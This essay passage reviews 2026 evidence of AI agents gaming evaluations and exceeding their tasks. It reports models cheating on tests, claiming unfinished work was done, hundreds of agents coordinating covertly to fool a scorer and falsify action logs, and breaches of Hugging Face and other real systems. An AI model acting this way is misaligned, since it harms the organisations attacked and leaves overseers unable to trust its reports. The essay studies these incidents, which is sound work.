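METR normally counts such runs as failures, which puts the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

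Relabelling a few runs can greatly change the estimate of a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Suppose the model attempts the ten longest tasks available, solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those four runs are dropped (three out of six) and 70% if cheating counts as success. In the last case, the model is still above 50% on these tasks, so its time horizon can only be estimated by extrapolating to longer ones.

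The highest figure is roughly what a grader would credit if it accepted every pass without checking for cheating. The lowest is more useful to someone who would reject results obtained by cheating, although it may still include cheating that METR missed. It may also understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on honestly. For this model, a pass on a long task is therefore weak evidence that the work is finished unless someone has checked how the model got the pass.

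The spread doesn't measure how often the model would cheat in ordinary use, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR was somewhat reassured that the misconduct was open enough to detect. It would worry more about a later model that showed much less misconduct, because that model might have learned to hide it.

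### Work that only sounds finished

Much of the behaviour Ryan Greenblatt describes in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) is less clearly cheating than extracting a hidden answer. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large, difficult tasks, often leaving them unsupervised for long periods. The models tended to oversell their work, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished.

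In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, and it didn't add the interruptions. The existing tests passed because they were still running the old code. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach". When he asked whether it had done the restructuring, it said it hadn't.

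In another case, a script for setting up new machines reported errors, but the model told him the job was done. On some kinds of very hard tasks with no clean automatic score, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

A second copy of the model can review the first copy's work, and Greenblatt found that this helps. But the first copy's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work had achieved something it hadn't. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to progress. He also required the model to declare that it had worked through a checklist before it could stop, but it sometimes declared this without having done so.

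Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks that a patchwork of habits causes much of it, and he doesn't regard it as deliberate sabotage.

These are one experienced user's impressions of two models that Anthropic has since improved on, and he chose tasks near the limit of what they could do. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex had less of the problem. But other evidence supports his account. Anthropic's own risk report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. An AI lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" commented on the LessWrong copy of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, objecting to the essay's mood but not to its particular claims.

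### Sound engineering and rejected research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested hard-to-check work under more controlled conditions. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One paper was about controlling the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

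The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those the authors had started with, but abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

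Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results in five instances, but the agent in charge caught each one before the final draft. A further run on one of the questions used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had often cheated on METR's tasks. It also produced a poor paper, but it reported a negative finding instead of inventing a positive one.

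Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and might have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which they disclose as a possible bias. Still, neither paper was borderline, and AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections.

### When a good check exists

Mathematics is the clearest case of difficult work that a machine can check. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports results on ten long-standing problems, each with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. People helped prepare the manuscripts, but OpenAI says its model produced the mathematical arguments.

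In October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and worries mainly about those without a Lean proof.

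A proof can pass Lean's check that its conclusion follows from its premises and still teach mathematicians little. In September, OpenAI's model produced a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said they believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's.

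The quality that a computer can verify was excellent and the explanation was poor, as "you get what you measure" would predict. This doesn't prove that training caused the difference. OpenAI describes the October manuscripts as raw research data, so some of the bad writing may be unrevised.

Large software projects can have good checks too. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun, his program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate it. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once, and after 11 days the translation passed Bun's full test suite on all six platforms.

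The model took shortcuts here as well when the immediate goal allowed it. When Sumner told it to get all the parts to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. He then changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject such workarounds. The reviewers were separate copies of the model that saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. The tests contained about a million checks, and the original program served as a reference for correct behaviour. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns both Bun and the model, so his account is not neutral, but it describes competent work on a very large task.

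### Potemkin work

Alex Mallen's argument about "Potemkin work", in Redwood Research's essay on fitness-seekers, is that a model trying to do well only where someone might check will do its worst work where checking is hardest. As the model gets better at looking good, people lose the ability to tell how bad its hard-to-check work is.

Mallen expects this to hurt safety research more than research on making AI more capable. Capability researchers can run an experiment and see whether a benchmark score goes up. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt likewise calls AI research "pretty verifiable". Safety researchers often have to judge whether an argument about a future system is sound, and there may be no experiment that can settle it.

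Suppose AI makes checkable work ten times faster and contributes nothing to the rest. If 80% of capability research is checkable, capability research as a whole speeds up about 3.6 times. If only 30% of safety research is checkable, safety research speeds up about 1.4 times. These percentages are invented, and the speedups hold only if AI's bad work on the rest is useless rather than harmful. If researchers believe that work and build on it, safety research could do worse.

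There is little evidence for such a gap so far. Greenblatt thinks the problem currently harms safety work only modestly more than capability work, and expects the difference to grow as companies fix the faults that cost them money. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents failed at both the paper on personas, which was close to safety research, and the other paper, which was ordinary machine learning. Capability research also includes choosing questions and abandoning bad ideas, which no benchmark scores directly, and nobody knows how much progress depends on these skills.

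Mallen also says that sloppy AI work could be good for safety in some circumstances. If people intend to slow AI development and do the safety research themselves, less useful AI would give them more time. The skills needed for vague, hard-to-check tasks may also be the ones that would trigger very rapid progress in capabilities.

### Poor motives, poor skills or poor practice

A model can do bad work on hard-to-check tasks even if it does not care about its score. It may lack the ability, or it may have had too little useful feedback in training to learn what good work looks like, a possibility Mallen himself raises. It may also have learned not to try very hard, for instance because training penalised long answers.

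The rejected papers look more like the result of poor judgement than like Potemkin work. A Potemkin paper would impress a reviewer at first, but one author called his agent's paper "dense and heavily hedged". Both papers also ran onto a tenth page, although the conference allowed nine and the agents had instructions about length. A reward maximiser would be unlikely to break a rule that anyone can check in seconds, or to leave half its budget unspent while its reviewers were still rejecting the draft.

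Greenblatt's cases fit the Potemkin account better. The model that left the conversion unfinished could say so as soon as he asked, so it had the information to write an honest summary. Inability might explain why it didn't finish the conversion, but not why it left the failure out of the summary. Either a trained habit of reporting success or an active wish to please a grader would explain that omission.

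In Anthropic's experiment, suppressing hidden grader awareness weakened presentation habits that graders seemed to encourage, which gives some support to the second of these explanations. But this result does little to explain why an agent chooses the wrong data for a research project.

Researchers could test the explanations by giving the same question to two copies of an agent. They would tell one copy that a reviewer will spend an hour on its report, and the other that an expert will spend a week on the report and all the logs. If the second copy chose better data and admitted more problems, that would show the first had held back effort or candour. If both reports had the same faults, lack of skill or practice would be more likely. The test works only if the agents believe what they are told and have equal time to work.

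### Giving the model a better target

The quickest remedy is to add checks while the model works. Greenblatt combined special instructions with reviewers tailored to the faults he was seeing. He estimates that this solved about 80% of one problem and about 50% of a related one, but it took a good deal of human judgement and slowed the work. He also noticed that reviewers judged a project less accurately when the agents had already used regular reviews to guide it, which is another example of Goodhart's law.

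Mallen would improve the reward itself, especially late in training and in fields such as safety research. He expects this to give a reward-seeker a better target, though not better motives. The model should adjust after only a few examples, because it mainly has to learn what now earns reward. A model whose work is poor because it lacks skill would need far more practice.

Good graders for such work are scarce. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might work as graders, since theirs consistently rejected the agents' bad papers. But the experiment included no good papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record.

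Truthful statements about what earns reward could also help here. In the research report example, hiding a problem saved the agent 1.6 points on average. If the company announced that it would fully audit one report in twenty, an extra penalty of more than 32 points for each hidden problem would remove that advantage. This would work only if the agent believed the announcement and the auditors could find the problem.

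Some work is easier to judge later. A year after the company changes its date library, it will know whether the report gave good advice. A model that cares only about its present score has no interest in next year's result, so Mallen suggests linking the two through a chain of forecasts. The report's reward today is a forecast of what another forecaster will say next month, that forecaster's reward depends on the forecast a month after that, and the last one depends on the actual outcome. If F₁, F₂ and so on are the forecasts, X is the outcome, and each forecaster gives an honest average of what it expects the next to say, then

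F₁ = E₁[F₂] = E₁[E₂[F₃]] = … = E₁[X]

E₁ is the average given what the first forecaster knows, and E₂ is the average given what the second knows. The equation holds because later forecasters know everything earlier ones knew, so the first forecast is also an unbiased estimate of the outcome.

The chain fails if the report can mislead every forecaster until the outcome arrives, or if the model can influence how people measure the outcome. Mallen would keep rewards based on long-term outcomes to a minority of the model's incentives, because gaming a long-term measurement could do more damage and because of the risk from outsiders' promises.

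## Incidents in which AI agents exceeded their assigned tasks

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and two METR researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the takeover story about Alex. Both accounts are detailed and draw on the agents' written reasoning, so they give more evidence about the agents' motives than incident reports usually can.

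### An impossible task and an imagined grader

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can use a given flaw in a program to break into it. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities.

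The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into with the specified flaw. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a scorer would check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of what they did next was an attempt to fool this scorer, though as far as METR could establish, OpenAI had never set one up.

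This is how a reward-seeker would behave. The agents also had a task they couldn't do and believed the grader was strict. According to the threshold calculation, tampering is most attractive when both are true.

### How the agents worked together

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal service, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that often cheated in METR's time-horizon tests.

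The agent that started the main message board later handed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer organised hundreds of other agents to look for ways to swap the target program for an easier one, falsify the record of their actions or tamper with the grading. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. The agents developed rules for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's plans. Towards the end, some signed their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation.

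The agents did not always cooperate well. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody answered. The agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR finds it hard to tell how much their coordination helped or distracted them.

Some of their experiments required an agent to put its own task at risk. The scorer ran only after an agent submitted its work and stopped, so an agent that set up an alarm to report on the scorer would never see the result. Several agents did this anyway to inform the others. When other agents urged one with a large remaining budget to end its run for such an experiment, it reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

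The sacrifice is hard to explain if the agents cared only about reward in their own episode, since such a model gains nothing from another copy's score. But the agents often had little to lose. Those that had already seen the forged flag thought their own score was lost, and recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent that still hoped to pass removed its alarm minutes before submitting. It had estimated the risk to its task at more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, and the possible benefit at less than 5%.

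A trained habit of teamwork might explain the rest. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool and believes the habit spread to improvised channels. During one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing other agents data they weren't meant to have, rose sharply.

### What they wanted from Hugging Face

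The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July one of them found a way to extract data from the company's servers. The share of agents on the board that had joined the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

METR had an AI model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier runs. It labelled 66 as more broadly interested in login details and shared infrastructure, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely, and it warns that the two main motives were often hard to separate.

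OpenAI instead emphasises that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Studying the scorer in order to fool it is a step towards reward tampering, while stealing an answer leaves the scorer alone. METR's account seems better supported, because many of the agents already had a way to produce the flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution to steal.

The instrumental convergence thesis would predict the agents' interest in generally useful access, since access helps with almost any plan, including a plan to pass a test. Neither account describes a plan to hold power for its own sake.

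### What the agents knew and what they hid

Many agents recognised that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to join, another avoided rebooting or deleting the company's machines, and a third vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to a dataset.

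METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which sent an alert. Redwood Research has suggested that one copy of a reward-seeker would readily report another in exchange for reward. This case doesn't refute that, because nobody had offered the agents anything for reporting, and one dismissed the idea as outside its task. But developers evidently can't rely on copies to report one another unprompted.

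At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% falsified small parts of it, apparently always as tests. The reasoning METR saw was about fooling the automated scorer. The agents also tried to get round automated security checks, but showed only rare and weak signs of trying to hide from people. The clearest signs were the harmless-sounding descriptions that some agents attached to malicious material they sent to Hugging Face. In their private reasoning, the agents were usually frank about what they were doing.

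These findings depend on a hurried investigation. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the research model, and left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions marked in the report.

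### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's training had rewarded similar conduct. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to access the hidden original and copied it into its answer, and training reinforced this behavior. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating, and probing of off-limits systems, became more common over the training runs that produced the research model.

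People at the company saw parts of the problem early. In late May, a team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

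Hugging Face caught the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack while investigating an alert about a separate intrusion into its own systems. In that intrusion, agents running a different research model had regained administrator access using material that the earlier agents had left behind, deliberately or not. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

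### Claude models that mistook real systems for targets

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the company described break-ins at three organisations during tests run with Irregular, an outside evaluation firm. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs. PBS reports that the earliest incidents date to April and that all of them involved a "capture the flag" exercise set in a fictional scenario.

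In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It failed to reach the fictional company, found the real one online and broke into its systems. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* says the model believed this was the intended target. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), it believed the repository was part of a simulation.

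Both models seem to have been doing the task as they understood it, which makes their conduct look more innocent than that of the agents at Hugging Face. But this is a poor reason to trust them. They behaved worse in a real situation because they mistook it for a test, whereas evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real life. A model can also settle on whichever belief lets it continue, as o3's late checkpoint did when it dismissed a warning about human review as a bluff.

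### The UK institute's tests on the live internet

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made 122 attempts at a cyber challenge using AI agents. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his software blog, says the attempts failed and caused no known harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. Its *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do.

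Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving it. Their method included deceiving a person, which METR saw little of at Hugging Face. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. This makes it less clear that the agents breached their instructions, but few human testers would need to be told not to deceive a stranger in this way.

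The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and Cyber Daily reports that it began investigating within an hour.

The institute counted the agents' actions even though the actions failed. Attempts are a better guide to what a model is aiming at than completed attacks, because completing an attack also takes skill. As a hypothetical example, if two models each tried to attack an outside target in 40% of runs, and one succeeded in 75% of its attempts and the other in 25%, the first would complete an attack in 30% of runs and the second in 10%, even though both tried equally often.

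### The same questions for each case

In this table, "unclear" means that the accounts described above do not settle the answer.

| Case | What was the agent pursuing? | Did it think it was being tested? | Did it try to keep what it gained? | Who noticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Mainly its score, by fooling the scorer | Yes, though many agents knew that Hugging Face was outside the test | Some agents set up lasting access; any purpose beyond the evaluation is unclear | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
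| Claude models at three organisations | Apparently the stated task | Yes in two incidents; unclear in the third | Unclear | Anthropic, in a later review |
| UK tests on the live internet | Apparently the stated task; the role of the score is unclear | Unclear | Unclear; the attempts failed | AISI, from unusual data transfers |
| OpenAI agents in OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Unclear | Unclear | They regained administrator access; whether they meant to keep it is unclear | OpenAI, from a security alert |

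None of these accounts shows an agent seeking lasting power as an end in itself. That is only mildly reassuring, because many of the answers are unclear and an agent with such an aim would have reason to hide it.

The table also doesn't fully distinguish agents that pursue the score from agents that pursue the stated task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the flag is both the goal people set and what earns the score, so an agent pursuing either one will usually do the same things. The difference was visible at Hugging Face because so many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents kept pursuing the score when they could no longer do the job.

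### Why the cases don't give a rate

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a behaviour is possible. Before July, cooperation between hundreds of agents against their developers' wishes was mostly theoretical. But individual cases are a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs.

Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 are about one in 23,500. The institute's 10 out of 122 are about one in 12, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. Much of this gap probably comes from how the two organisations ran their tests and what they counted. The institute gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, and its total included runs in which a model merely could have found a way online.

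Neither figure applies to ordinary use. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that its standard product instructions and software could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym. That result is preliminary, and OpenAI was testing its own products.

Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so these are unlikely to be isolated accidents. But estimating how often such incidents happen would also require knowing how many runs went well and how thoroughly anyone had checked the runs.

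Predicting what a more capable model would do is harder still. Agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board at OpenAI, which suggests that greater persistence could make the problem worse. But a more capable model might also solve more tasks honestly and have less reason to cheat, though on an impossible task its greater skill would mainly help it cheat.

### A first step towards control or too much zeal

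One can read the Hugging Face case as an early form of seizing control. The agents took over systems that nobody had given them, got round one set of restrictions after another, tried to corrupt the process that scored them, and recruited others to help. Most of them knew or could have known that the work was unauthorised, and none told a human.

One can also read the incident as overzealous work on a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Some of the remaining agents told the board or decided to wait when Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI has identified particular behaviours that its training rewarded by mistake, and it can try to stop rewarding them.

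The second reading describes the agents' motives better, but it does less to rule out the first than it may seem to, because in Cotra's story Alex also seizes control for the sake of its reward. Neither report shows the July agents trying to stop people from correcting them or shutting them down, but they had little occasion to. Most of the agents leading the attack stopped abruptly early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Nobody had tested whether they would obey an order to stop.

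The second reading also assumes that developers can see such conduct and correct it. The agents' frank reasoning supports the assumption that they can see it, and OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since added would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But people had seen warnings since May and misjudged them. Correction is also risky, because penalising visible misconduct may teach a model to be more patient. Removing the impossible tasks would remove the immediate cause, but it wouldn't change how the model responds to the next task it can't do.

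Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that, after the first announcements, OpenAI reported limited use of four accounts on other outside services and said that the incidents involving the UK institute and Irregular were separate. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the most serious ones. Its own investigation did not cover how the July agents' behaviour arose in training, or whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answers to those two questions would better help decide between the two readings than more detail about the attack would.
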